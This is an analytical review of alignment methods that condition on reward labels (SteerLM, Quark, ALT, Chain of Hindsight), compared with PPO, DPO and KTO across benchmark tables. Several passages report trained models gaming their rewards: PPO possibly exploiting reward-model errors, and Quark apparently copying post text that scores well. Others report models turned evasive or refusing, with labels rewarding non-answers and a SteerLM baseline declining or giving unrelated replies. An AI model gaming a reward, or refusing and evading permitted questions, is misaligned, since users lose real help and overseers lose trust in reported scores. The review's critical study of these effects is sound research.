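Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, trained five versions of an 8-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA. They began with SFT on about 100,000 examples from public datasets, their own annotators and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. They then trained a reward model on human preferences from Anthropic's helpfulness data and Open Assistant, and used it to score a mixed set of about 100,000 responses from the SFT and preference data. They rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three methods continued from the SFT model using these scored responses:

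- Conditioning, which they call conditional alignment, puts the score in front of the response as a number with one decimal place.
- Filtering trains only on responses that score above average.
- Reward-weighted regression trains on every response and multiplies its loss by $\exp(\text{score}/5)$.

The PPO run used the same reward model and took its prompts from the same 100,000 examples, but the model wrote its own responses. GPT-4 then rated each model's answers on a scale of 1 to 10. The 160 test prompts came from MT-Bench and an older set by the developers of the Vicuna chatbot.

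| Method | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 |
| SFT | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 |

Conditioning and PPO perform about equally well here. An average lead of 0.04 over 160 answers is about six points, so a single answer that GPT-4 judged very differently could reverse it. Each method also did better on some of the prompt sets. When people ranked the five answers to each prompt, conditioning and PPO again came out about equal, followed by filtering, SFT and reward-weighted regression. Hu and colleagues report that conditioning used about 9% as much GPU time as PPO.

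Conditioning's lead over reward-weighted regression is more informative than the tie for the highest score. Most scores were between −2.5 and 2.5, so most weights were between about 0.6 and 1.65. Reward-weighted regression was therefore close to ordinary SFT on a mixture that included responses people had rejected, and it lowered the SFT model's average from 6.45 to 5.62. Conditioning used the same mixture but showed the model each response's score, so the model could learn from the poor responses without copying them, and its average rose to 7.06.

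The filtering result is harder to interpret. Filtering and conditioning have the same target if both use the same label, but this experiment used different labels. The filter kept everything above the average, while the researchers asked the conditioned model for a score of 5, which is five standard deviations above the average. A score of 5 worked better than one closer to the data, which is some evidence that a model can extrapolate from a written score, at least for this reward scale and model.

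The evaluation has several weaknesses. Each model wrote only one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and the scores have no error bars. GPT-4, the judge, saw all five answers in one prompt, with the conditioned model's first, PPO's second and the SFT model's last. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, but the printed template uses the same order for every question. Judges of this kind are known to be sensitive to order, so any benefit from being listed first went to the conditioned model.

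The human reviewers judged richness of content, clarity and friendliness of tone, and deliberately ignored truthfulness. This matters in one published example, where the models were asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The conditioned model answered 200 million and attributed the figure to a report by the International Telecommunication Union. The PPO model gave only a daily figure, 70 billion, which is about 49 million a minute. GPT-4 gave the conditioned model 9 and the PPO model 7, praising the first for its detail. The two figures differ by a factor of four, and GPT-4's explanation does not address which is closer to the truth.

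Length and detail also explain part of the gap to the other three models. When asked whether job creation or technological progress should come first, the conditioned model wrote a balanced paragraph (which GPT-4 scored 8.5) and the PPO model listed four considerations (8). The SFT model replied with one short sentence (5.5) and the reward-weighted model with two words (4). Conditioning and PPO both taught the model to write a proper answer, but a better SFT dataset might have done the same.

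### A benchmark lead that Arena voters did not share

Dong and colleagues reported in 2023 that human and automatic judges preferred SteerLM's responses to those of several models trained with RLHF. Models from different developers also differ in base model and data, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the training method than a comparison within one team.

In *HelpSteer*, also from 2023, Wang and colleagues used SteerLM on Llama 2 70B, with Open Assistant as the only fine-tuning data. The model scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, which they describe as the highest score at the time for an open model that needed no training data from a stronger one. They also ran a blind test in which twelve volunteers, all with at least an undergraduate education in computer science or a related field, each ranked three models' responses to 20 prompts. Each of the 80 prompts received three rankings. Agreement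 was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383 (the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters). The margin of error on a win rate would be about 6 percentage points if all 240 rankings were independent, and about 11 if the three rankings of a prompt counted as only one. A test of this size can detect a large difference between two methods but not a small one.

A larger human comparison came a few months later. In the appendix to *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues list ten models with their MT-Bench scores and their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The ratings date from 15 March 2024. Two of the ten models share the Llama 2 70B base:

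| Model | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM model (Llama 2 70B) | 7.54 | 6.57 | 1076 |
| Llama 2 70B | 6.86 | 6.01 | 1082 |

The second entry, listed only as "Llama 2 70B", is presumably the chat version, which Meta trained with RLHF. The SteerLM model leads it by more than half a point on MT-Bench with either judge but trails it by six Elo points on the Arena, an expected win rate of 49%. With the newer judge, a straight line fitted to all ten models gives about 67 Elo points per MT-Bench point, so a lead of 0.56 should have been worth about 38 Elo points, or a win rate of 55%. Two models are too few to show that conditioning inflates MT-Bench scores in general, but the example suggests that a half-point lead on MT-Bench may not mean that users prefer the model.

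MT-Bench uses the judge's own answers as references for its 30 coding, math and reasoning questions, and Wang and colleagues found that the older GPT-4 judge had got 13 of them wrong. They replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo and verified the new reference answers by hand. GPT-4 Turbo's scores averaged 0.8 points lower and explained 82% of the variation in the ten models' Arena ratings, compared with 70% for the older judge. The 7.54 in *HelpSteer* comes from the older judge.

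### Llama 3 70B with one reward model

*HelpSteer2* itself, from 2024, offers the most complete comparison. Wang and colleagues aligned Llama 3 70B by all three methods and used a single reward model, also built on Llama 3 70B, to guide them. The runs went as follows:

- SFT used Daring Anteater. About 93% of its conversations are synthetic, written by Mixtral and by an earlier aligned version of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. DPO and PPO both started from this SFT model.
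- DPO trained on 7,221 pairs from the HelpSteer2 data, with the response that people rated more helpful as the preferred one. Iterative DPO continued from there. The model wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed the new pairs.
- PPO ran for 64 steps of 128 responses each on HelpSteer2 prompts.
- SteerLM relabelled Daring Anteater with the reward model's scores and conditioned on them. SteerLM 2.0 followed in two iterations, each with ten responses per prompt.

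GPT-4 Turbo judged the MT-Bench answers. The figures for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the base model, come from public leaderboards.

| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 (standard error) | Arena-Hard (95% interval) | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 8.12 | 0.5900 | 30.20 (1.07) | 37.9 (−2.8, +2.4) | 1,057 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 0.6181 | 34.40 (1.38) | 41.1 (−2.0, +2.2) | 1,683 |
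| SFT | 7.96 | 0.6025 | 32.87 (1.40) | 39.6 (−2.3, +2.4) | 1,514 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.6321 | 30.70 (1.36) | 41.8 (−2.3, +2.3) | 1,532 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.6328 | 29.17 (1.35) | 42.5 (−2.1, +2.4) | 1,492 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.5629 | 33.17 (1.38) | 39.9 (−2.4, +2.0) | 1,497 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.5919 | 31.10 (1.37) | 39.3 (−2.6, +2.4) | 1,444 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first iteration | 8.24 | 0.5911 | 31.10 (1.35) | 38.8 (−2.3, +2.7) | 1,523 |
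| SteerLM 2.0, second iteration | 8.28 | 0.5913 | 29.93 (1.35) | 39.1 (−2.2, +2.4) | 1,472 |

The version in the proceedings of the NeurIPS conference has the same figures as the June 2024 preprint.

Each method does best on different benchmarks. SteerLM 2.0 has the highest MT-Bench score, iterative DPO leads on TruthfulQA and Arena-Hard, and PPO is the best of the trained models on AlpacaEval, though Llama 3 70B Instruct scores higher. PPO has the lowest TruthfulQA score in the table.

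All three SteerLM models score below plain SFT on TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, though the differences are small on Arena-Hard and between one and three points on AlpacaEval. Conditioning improves on SFT only on MT-Bench, which Wang and colleagues also used to choose among training checkpoints. PPO scores higher than SFT on MT-Bench, matches it on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and scores lower on TruthfulQA. DPO scores higher than SFT on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, where it scores lower.

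### Which of these gaps are real?

On MT-Bench, SteerLM 2.0 leads PPO by 0.15 and iterative DPO by 0.19. Each score is an average over 160 answers, one per prompt, so a lead of 0.15 is 24 points in total and would disappear if three more of SteerLM 2.0's answers scored 1 instead of 9. The paper gives no standard error for MT-Bench. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a guess, the standard error of each average would be 0.16. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because all models answered the same prompts, but the leads are still too small to count as established.

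AlpacaEval's published standard errors give a 95% margin of about 3.8 points for the difference between two models, if their errors are independent. PPO's lead of 3.2 over the second iteration of SteerLM 2.0 is within that margin, and its lead of 4.0 over iterative DPO is just outside it. On Arena-Hard, where the margin is about 3.2, iterative DPO leads the second iteration of SteerLM 2.0 by 3.4, just outside the margin, and leads PPO by 2.6, which is within it. Seven trained models and four benchmarks give many pairs to compare, so a few gaps of this size would turn up by chance.

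The TruthfulQA result for PPO is more reliable. Each question's score lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. With 817 questions, the standard error is at most 0.0175 for a model's average and 0.025 for the difference between two models. PPO scores 0.070 below iterative DPO, nearly three times that maximum standard error for a difference. SteerLM scores about 0.041 below iterative DPO, or 1.7 times the maximum, so this gap is probably real too.

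A model can lose points on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA without writing more falsehoods. Wang and colleagues suspect that the HelpSteer2 prompts contain few multiple-choice questions, so PPO drifted in a direction that hurt performance on this format. They attribute DPO's gain to the data, where ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. The more helpful response in a pair is therefore nearly always the more correct one, and choosing the more correct response is close to what the benchmark tests.

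Choosing checkpoints on MT-Bench inflates every method's score there, because the best of several noisy results is partly luck. It is not clear that this favours conditioning. PPO had 16 checkpoints to choose from and DPO about the same number. The PPO search covered five learning rates and five KL penalties, and the DPO search four learning rates and two penalties, whereas only one learning rate is reported for SteerLM 2.0. However, Wang and colleagues tuned SteerLM's target label, which PPO and DPO do not have. The preprint lists as limitations that training was on a "best-effort basis" and that the figures may fall short of what optimal tuning would give.

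Each iteration of SteerLM 2.0 used 200,000 sampled responses, as did iterative DPO, while PPO used only 8,192. PPO also used 32 node-hours of compute, compared with 1,184 for SteerLM 2.0. A longer PPO run might have done better, or it might have exploited the reward model's errors and done worse. The table covers one short PPO run with a very weak KL penalty, which is not enough to establish how well PPO can do with this reward model.

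The methods also had different objectives, even though they shared a reward model. For PPO and for the pairs in iterative DPO, Wang and colleagues combined three of the reward model's five outputs into one number, $0.65\times$ helpfulness $+\;0.8\times$ correctness $+\;0.45\times$ coherence. SteerLM used all five outputs and asked for moderate complexity and verbosity, which might have helped it avoid padding. However, length is unlikely to explain any of the differences among the models trained from Daring Anteater, because their average response lengths are all between 1,444 and 1,532 characters.

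Wang and colleagues attribute SteerLM's success on MT-Bench, where questions often contain several requirements and come with a follow-up, to training on ten responses per prompt. They argue that these responses are similar except in details that affect the reward, so the model learns to satisfy many requirements at once. This explanation fits SteerLM 2.0 but not the original SteerLM, which was not trained on such groups of responses and already scored 8.17, 0.21 above SFT. The two iterations of SteerLM 2.0 added only another 0.11. Conditioning may instead help mostly with follow-up questions, which AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard don't include. The published averages do not separate the two turns, so they can't be used to test this.

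### Where conditioning lost to DPO

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested conditioning on four Pythia models, from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and on the original Llama at 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined Anthropic's HH conversations, Open Assistant and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit. The conditioning was one-pass and used only two labels. The models trained separately on the two responses in each preference pair, with the preferred one marked by a "good" token and the rejected one by a "bad" token, and were given "good" at inference.

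The comparison included conditioning, DPO, another preference method called SLiC, and a variant of PPO. GPT-4 judged whether each model's response was more helpful, harmless and concise than the SFT target response for the same prompt. Humans wrote many of these targets, so a win rate of 50% is hard to reach.

DPO and the PPO variant matched or beat conditioning and SLiC at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above, after correction for multiple comparisons. Only the 13B and 30B Llama models trained with DPO or the PPO variant reached a win rate of 50% or more. At 7 billion parameters and below, no method improved noticeably on SFT alone, so results at those sizes are weak evidence of which method is better.

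In this experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a simplified version of PPO, without sampling or a reward model. It learns from the same fixed responses as DPO, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. PPO normally limits how far each update can move from an earlier copy of the model, and it refreshes that copy during training. This version never refreshes the copy, and to compensate it lets a token's probability change by up to a factor of four in either direction, where PPO usually allows about 20%. It keeps PPO's clipped loss, a KL penalty and a network that estimates the value of each position. It performed as well as DPO at every model size except 30B, where DPO was ahead. The result is surprising, but it cannot show how conditioning compares with a PPO model that learns from its own responses.

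GPT-4 was also an imprecise judge. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared it with human raters on 214 prompts, using two Mistral 7B models, one trained with DPO and the other with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method their paper proposes. Human raters preferred the KTO model's answers to the SFT targets 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference. GPT-4 preferred them 65.2% and 60.0% of the time, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on only about two-thirds of individual prompts. If GPT-4 understates differences in the same way elsewhere, conditioning's true deficit could be larger than the plotted one, or there could be a real difference at the model sizes where GPT-4 detected none.

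### Why the two 2024 studies disagree

On Llama 3 70B, one round of conditioning matched PPO and DPO on MT-Bench, but in the KTO experiment it did worse than DPO. Much of the difference comes from the label. The rarer the requested label, the more one round can raise a response's probability. When the labels come from pairs, about half of the responses are "good", so conditioning can at most double a response's probability. With a more detailed label that fits one response in twenty, it can raise the probability by up to a factor of twenty.

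This limit mattered because the models were compared with the SFT targets, which were a subset of the preferred responses in the data. A perfectly trained model that conditions on "good" reproduces those preferred responses, so in theory it writes at best about as well as the SFT targets and wins about half the time. Sampling at a low temperature could raise its win rate somewhat, and imperfect training lowers it. DPO is not limited in this way, because it widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses beyond what the data contain. This helps explain why only DPO and the PPO variant reached 50%.

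A one-bit label can still be useful. KTO learns from the same "good" and "bad" labels, but its loss raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones relative to a reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it matched or beat DPO at every model size from about 1 to 30 billion parameters. Conditioning got less out of these labels than KTO did.

The learning rate may also have held conditioning back. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that, unless they state otherwise, they used DPO's default rate for all methods to keep the comparison like for like. At the 8-billion scale that default is $5\times10^{-7}$. Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA used $5\times10^{-6}$ for conditioning, ten times as much, and so did the *HelpSteer* team. Batch sizes and optimizers differed too, so the rates are not strictly comparable. But Ethayarajh and colleagues found that their own method needed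 a learning rate two to ten times DPO's, and conditioning, which uses a supervised loss, may well need the same.

Model size is a poor explanation. In the KTO experiment, conditioning fell clearly behind only as models grew, so on that trend it should have done even worse at 70 billion parameters. Repeated sampling doesn't explain much either, since the original SteerLM matched PPO on MT-Bench without it.

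The quality of the training responses probably matters more than the choice of method. Conditioning reweights the responses it is given, and Daring Anteater consists mostly of responses from a strong model that had already been aligned. The SFT model trained on them scored 7.96 on MT-Bench before any conditioning, within 0.2 of Llama 3 70B Instruct. On this base model, changing the SFT data from Open Assistant to Daring Anteater raised the MT-Bench score by 1.21 points, about five times the largest gap between any two of the aligned models (0.24).

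The same pair of datasets shows when conditioning is worth the trouble. Open Assistant is crowd-sourced and uneven, and there the reward model's labels helped on every benchmark:

| Training on Open Assistant | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.75 | 0.5137 | 13.94 | 9.8 | 676 |
| SteerLM | 7.44 | 0.5713 | 20.87 | 19.2 | 1,001 |

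These gains are several times the published margins of error on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, unlike any that conditioning achieved with Daring Anteater. Longer answers may explain part of the improvement, since length grew by almost half, although AlpacaEval corrects for this. The pattern agrees with the theory that conditioning on the top label changes little when nearly all responses to a prompt are good, because the label fits most of them, but has more effect when the responses vary widely and the label separates them. Wang and colleagues did not run DPO or PPO from the Open Assistant model, so we don't know whether either would have gained more from the same uneven start.

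## How do the methods compare on toxicity, summarization and harmless dialogue?

Iterative conditioning has its best published results on narrow tasks with small models. It produced less toxic text than PPO, matched PPO on Reddit summaries as judged by GPT-4, and came close to a DPO model on harmless dialogue. These experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and their design often favours conditioning. In several, the researchers trained the conditioned model themselves but downloaded the PPO or DPO model, and the same system often scored responses in both training and the final test.

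### Toxicity

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text from language models. They trained GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) on 85,000 of these prompts and tested it on 10,000 others that are not toxic. The model wrote 25 continuations for each test prompt, and the Perspective API rated the toxicity of each from 0 to 1. The main measure, average maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Another measure is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and a low value usually means fluent writing.

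They also wrote their own version of PPO with a KL penalty and trained it on the same task. To test generalization, they ran the models on WritingPrompts, a set of short-story prompts not used in training.

| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Average maximum toxicity, story prompts | Story prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
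| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.572 | 61.0% |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.234 | 4.8% |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.193 | 1.8% |

Both methods removed most of GPT-2's toxicity, but Quark beat PPO on every measure in the table. With 10,000 prompts and scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of the difference between two averages is at most about 0.007, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap of 0.022. Differences between training runs might explain it, but Lu and colleagues did not train enough copies with different random seeds to give error bars. They also describe a search over Quark's main settings (the number of quantiles, the strength of the KL penalty and the frequency of sampling) but no such search for PPO. PPO is sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might have closed a gap this small.

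The Perspective API supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the table shows which method scored better on that classifier. Human raters are a more independent check, and they saw less of a difference. Lu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each comparison between Quark's continuation and a baseline's. On RealToxicityPrompts, the raters judged Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons with PPO, judged PPO's less toxic in 12%, and saw no difference in the rest. On the story prompts, Quark led by 15% to 8%. The 1,200 comparisons covered six baselines and two prompt sets, or about 100 for each combination, so the 15% to 8% split could easily be due to chance. Raters also found Quark's text more fluent than PPO's (28% to 18%) and more relevant to the prompt (22% to 14%), which is consistent with its lower perplexity.

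Quark had a similar advantage over PPO at changing the sentiment of text. When rewarded for positive writing, the Quark model continued 46.6% of negative prompts positively and the PPO model 43.1%. When the task was reversed, 27.5% of Quark's continuations of positive prompts were still positive, compared with 32.2% of PPO's. Human raters favored Quark more clearly on this second task, judging its text more negative in 37% of comparisons and PPO's in 21%.

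A low toxicity score can also come with worse writing. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the best quantile, average maximum toxicity on their validation prompts fell from the full method's 0.194 to 0.115. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the measure of word-pair variety dropped from about 0.8 to 0.43. In the full method, training on the poorer samples with their labels attached kept the model from narrowing to a small set of safe phrases.

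### Words in place of reward tokens

Quark's reward tokens are new symbols that have no meaning to the model before training. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) replaces them with phrases the model already knows. Its method, ALT, sorts responses into five quantiles as Quark does, then labels them "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". At inference, the developer requests "nontoxic". The paper repeats Quark's toxicity experiment with GPT-2 large and reports an average maximum toxicity of 0.082, 62% lower than with PPO.

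That percentage uses the PPO score from the Quark paper, which was measured with an older version of the classifier. The Quark team queried the Perspective API between January and May 2022, and the ALT team queried it between September and November 2023. When the ALT team evaluated Quark's published checkpoint with the newer version, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148 with no change to the model.

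| Model | When scored | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2022 | 0.218 | 4.4% |
| Quark | 2022 | 0.196 | 3.5% |
| Quark, same checkpoint | 2023 | 0.148 | 1.8% |
| ALT | 2023 | 0.082 | 0.4% |

ALT's improvement over the rescored Quark is about 45%. Nobody has published PPO's score on the newer version of the classifier. If it fell in the same proportion as Quark's, it would be about 0.165, and ALT's reduction relative to PPO would be about 50%, which is still a large gain.

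Even the comparison between Quark's 0.148 and ALT's 0.082 is imperfect. ALT was trained and tested on the 2023 version of the classifier, while the Quark checkpoint was trained against the 2022 version. ALT's loss also includes a bonus for varied output that does not appear in Quark's published objective. Retraining Quark could have settled both points. On the story prompts, ALT scores 0.113 and the rescored Quark 0.193. The Quark figure is identical to the original, so it was probably copied. The toxicity results are all automatic scores, with no human evaluation.

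### Reddit summaries

The summarization experiment compares words with tokens more fairly, because the ALT team trained both models itself. The task is to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with the posters' own summaries as references. Training started from a version of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, that CarperAI had fine-tuned on these summaries. CarperAI, an open-source research group, also supplied the reward model and the PPO model used for comparison.

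In each of ten rounds, the team drew 2,048 posts, sampled 96 summaries of each and scored them with the reward model. They divided the 96 summaries into five quantiles by score and trained on two from each quantile. To mark the quantiles, ALT used the labels "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible", and Quark used five reward tokens.

The original Quark ranks all samples in one pool, but the team found it crucial to rank each post's summaries separately. This is probably because a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores are comparable only within one prompt, so in a single pool the top quantile could fill up with mediocre summaries of posts that tend to score high. Toxicity doesn't have this problem, because the Perspective API rates every text on the same scale.

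| Model | Reward model score | Mean length | Perplexity | Win rate against PPO (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.89 | 31.3 | 1.96 | not reported |
| PPO | 3.38 | 67.5 | 2.29 | – |
| Quark | 3.52 | 49.4 | 1.82 | 36% |
| ALT | 3.58 | 46.1 | 2.20 | 50% |

Quark and ALT both got higher reward scores than PPO. GPT-4 compared the methods' summaries of 1,000 test posts and preferred Quark's to PPO's only 36% of the time, while ALT tied with PPO. The margin of error is about three points, so chance is very unlikely to explain Quark's loss. On 100 news articles, a kind of text the models had not trained on, Quark won 40% of comparisons with PPO and ALT won 48%, with a margin of error of about ten points.

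The reward model's scores therefore poorly predict which of these models GPT-4 prefers. Quark and ALT differ by only 0.06 in reward but by 14 points in win rate, and PPO has the lowest reward of the three but a win rate at least as high as either. GPT-4's preference for long answers may have helped PPO, whose summaries are more than twice as long as the SFT model's. But length can't explain why ALT did better than Quark, since ALT's summaries are slightly shorter.

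Quark may have learned to copy from the post. Its summaries have lower perplexity under the SFT model than the SFT model's own summaries, and copied text is easy to predict. In one published example, a woman asks for advice about telling her parents about her boyfriend. Quark's summary strings together sentences from her post and ends with her remark that she really needs "that" right now, without explaining what "that" is. A reward model might well give such a summary a good score for accuracy. One example is weak evidence, though, and the team does not discuss it.

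ALT's summaries are about a third shorter than PPO's, so tying with PPO is a good result when the judge, GPT-4, favors longer summaries. Part of the brevity comes from the training setup and not from conditioning. To limit the effect of GPT-4's length bias, ALT was trained only on summaries that finished within 64 tokens, while PPO's summaries average more than 64.

### What "20% of the samples" means

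*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* reports that ALT matched PPO with about 20% of the training samples, 19,000 against PPO's 116,000. These samples are posts, and ALT's figure matches the roughly 18,800 different posts expected from drawing 2,048 posts ten times with replacement from a training set of 116,000. But the model wrote 96 summaries for each post drawn, about 1.97 million in total, and the reward model scored them all.

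The 116,000 figure for PPO is the size of the training set. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial on CarperAI's GPT-J pipeline, lists 116,722 training posts and describes PPO as writing one summary for each post in a batch, scoring it and updating the model. One pass over the posts would produce about 117,000 summaries, so PPO would need 17 passes to sample as many as ALT did. The number of passes it made is unclear, and the download page for CarperAI's model, *openai_summarize_tldr_ppo*, has no model card, where developers normally record such details.

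If PPO made only a few passes, ALT needed several times as many sampled summaries to reach the same quality. In that case it also trained on more summaries, about 205,000 in total, or ten for each post drawn. ALT used fewer posts, which need no human labels for either method. That saving would matter mainly where prompts are scarce.

CarperAI's PPO model is a reasonable baseline but no longer a strong one. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) applied PPO to summarization at several model sizes in *trlX*, the paper on CarperAI's training software. People preferred the PPO model's summaries to the SFT model's more than 70% of the time at 6 and 20 billion parameters. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports similar GPT-4 win rates for PPO over SFT on the same dataset, 70.4% with Pythia 2.8B and 68.4% with Llama 2 7B. Adding a stage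 that finds the PPO model's unsatisfactory responses and uses them to improve it raised these rates to 79.2% and 72.5%. A model that ties with plain PPO would probably lose to the improved version.

### Free-form feedback

The ALT paper also tested whether whole sentences would make better labels on the Reddit task. It replaced the reward model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote a comment of at most ten words on each summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence. Training on these comments did not improve the conditioned model. After six rounds its reward score was 2.82, slightly below the SFT model's 2.89, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the SFT model's 51% of the time and to PPO's 33% of the time.

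The team suspects that GPT-3.5 Turbo's comments were too unreliable to learn from, and found that it gave contradictory comments about the same summary. Their published samples support this suspicion, since some nearly identical comments came with different scores out of 3. "Lacks depth in coverage and emotional context, accurate but concise" came with a 2, and "Lacks depth in coverage and context, but concise and coherent" with a 1. Learning what the second comment means would teach a model little about how to avoid receiving it.

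There may be a more basic problem that better feedback would only partly solve. Conditioning needs enough examples of each label, and free-form comments are nearly all different. Some also apply only to a particular post, such as a comment that a summary left out detail about an odour, so the model can't learn anything from them about other posts. With five fixed phrases, every phrase occurs thousands of times. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was given a fixed set of labels in the dialogue experiment, its judgements were more consistent and the training worked.

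### Chain of Hindsight

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts the comparison between a good and a bad answer in the training text. Each example contains the prompt, then the word "Bad" and a poor answer, then "Good" and a better one, so the model learns to write the better answer after seeing the poor one. At inference the developer supplies only the prompt and "Good". Like SteerLM, the method is one-pass conditioning. It uses a fixed set of human comparisons covering summaries, web-based question answering and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues.

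Liu and colleagues compared Chain of Hindsight with SFT, conditioning on a single label, and PPO, using GPT-J and another open model, OPT. They hired 75 people to choose between pairs of outputs. Each cell below gives the percentages of comparisons that Chain of Hindsight won, tied and lost.

| Opponent | Summaries, average of three questions | Dialogue, helpfulness | Dialogue, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
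| SFT | 44.0 / 27.9 / 28.2 | 34.7 / 45.7 / 19.6 | 44.0 / 37.4 / 18.6 |
| Plain conditioning | 42.3 / 28.2 / 29.6 | 31.3 / 46.9 / 21.8 | 42.4 / 35.2 / 22.4 |
| PPO | 45.3 / 24.0 / 30.8 | 33.4 / 40.8 / 25.8 | 40.3 / 38.8 / 20.9 |

Chain of Hindsight won every comparison, and its largest lead over PPO in dialogue was on harmlessness. The table also gives reason to doubt the PPO baseline. On summaries, Chain of Hindsight beat SFT by 15.8 points and PPO by 14.5, which suggests that raters saw little improvement in PPO over SFT. The PPO models that Havrilla and colleagues trained won more than 70% of human comparisons with SFT. Preferences aren't always consistent across pairs of models, and the two studies used different base models and instructions to raters. Still, if PPO had been that much better than SFT, Chain of Hindsight should have beaten it by a much smaller margin than it beat SFT. Liu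 and colleagues report that they tuned PPO and the reward model for the best possible results.

The raters never compared plain conditioning with PPO directly. Judging by how far each lost to Chain of Hindsight, the two were about level, with plain conditioning slightly ahead on summaries and PPO slightly ahead in dialogue. PPO scored higher on the automatic measures for both tasks. The measure for summaries, ROUGE, counts words shared with a human-written summary and is a weak guide to quality here. The Weights & Biases tutorial reports that PPO lowered the ROUGE score in CarperAI's own pipeline, even though it was meant to produce summaries that people like better.

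The wording of the labels mattered less for Chain of Hindsight than in the ALT experiments. By default, Liu and colleagues varied the phrasing, with templates such as "a good summary is" and "a worse summary is". When they used only "Good" and "Bad" as labels, raters saw no difference in 74.3% of comparisons, preferred the varied phrasing in 15.1%, and preferred the simple labels in 10.6%. Most of the gain seems to come from showing the model both answers together. The gain also depends on model size. On summaries, Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than SFT with small models but better as the models grew.

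### Harmless and helpful dialogue

A model can become harmless by refusing everything, so harmlessness is only informative alongside helpfulness. The ALT team combined the two in one set of labels for Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each response into "Harmless and very helpful", "Harmless and helpful", "Harmless and not helpful" or "Harmful". The team started from an SFT version of Pythia 2.8B and trained it for 20 rounds, each with 2,048 prompts and 20 responses per prompt. The SFT model responded without a label in the first round, and in later rounds the team conditioned the model on the top label when sampling.

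On 1,000 test prompts, ALT increased the number of responses in the top category by 49% and reduced the number of harmful ones by 50%. It produced fewer harmful responses than a downloaded DPO version of Pythia 2.8B and came close to it on harmlessness and helpfulness combined.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had labelled the training data, was again the grader. ALT had trained for 20 rounds to produce responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo would label "Harmless and very helpful", while the DPO model had never trained on its labels. This gave ALT an advantage that it would not have had with human graders. The DPO model's responses also averaged about 240 tokens against ALT's 120, and more than 70% of them hit the length limit and stopped mid-answer. This made the DPO model a weak baseline, and ALT only came close to matching it.

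The instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo include a handful of labelled examples that show what the top label rewarded. In one, a user asks how to find out whether his girlfriend is cheating, and a reply that only asks him to describe the situation in more detail is labelled "Harmless and very helpful". In another, a user asks what an ethnic slur means. A reply explaining that the word is a slur is labelled "Harmful", while one claiming not to know is labelled "Harmless and helpful". A model that learns these labels well would be polite and evasive. In the team's published sample, a user asks what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, and the ALT model responds with sympathy and repeated requests to hear more, without answering or refusing.

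### Why SteerLM did badly

The ALT paper also reports a baseline it calls SteerLM, trained on the same dialogues. This baseline did not produce a larger share of responses than the SFT model in either of the two helpful categories. It became less harmful by becoming less helpful, for instance by declining to answer or giving unrelated replies. Its text also got worse, with perplexity far above the SFT model's. Asked the shampoo question, it repeated several times that the sister is not a person who is living in the world.

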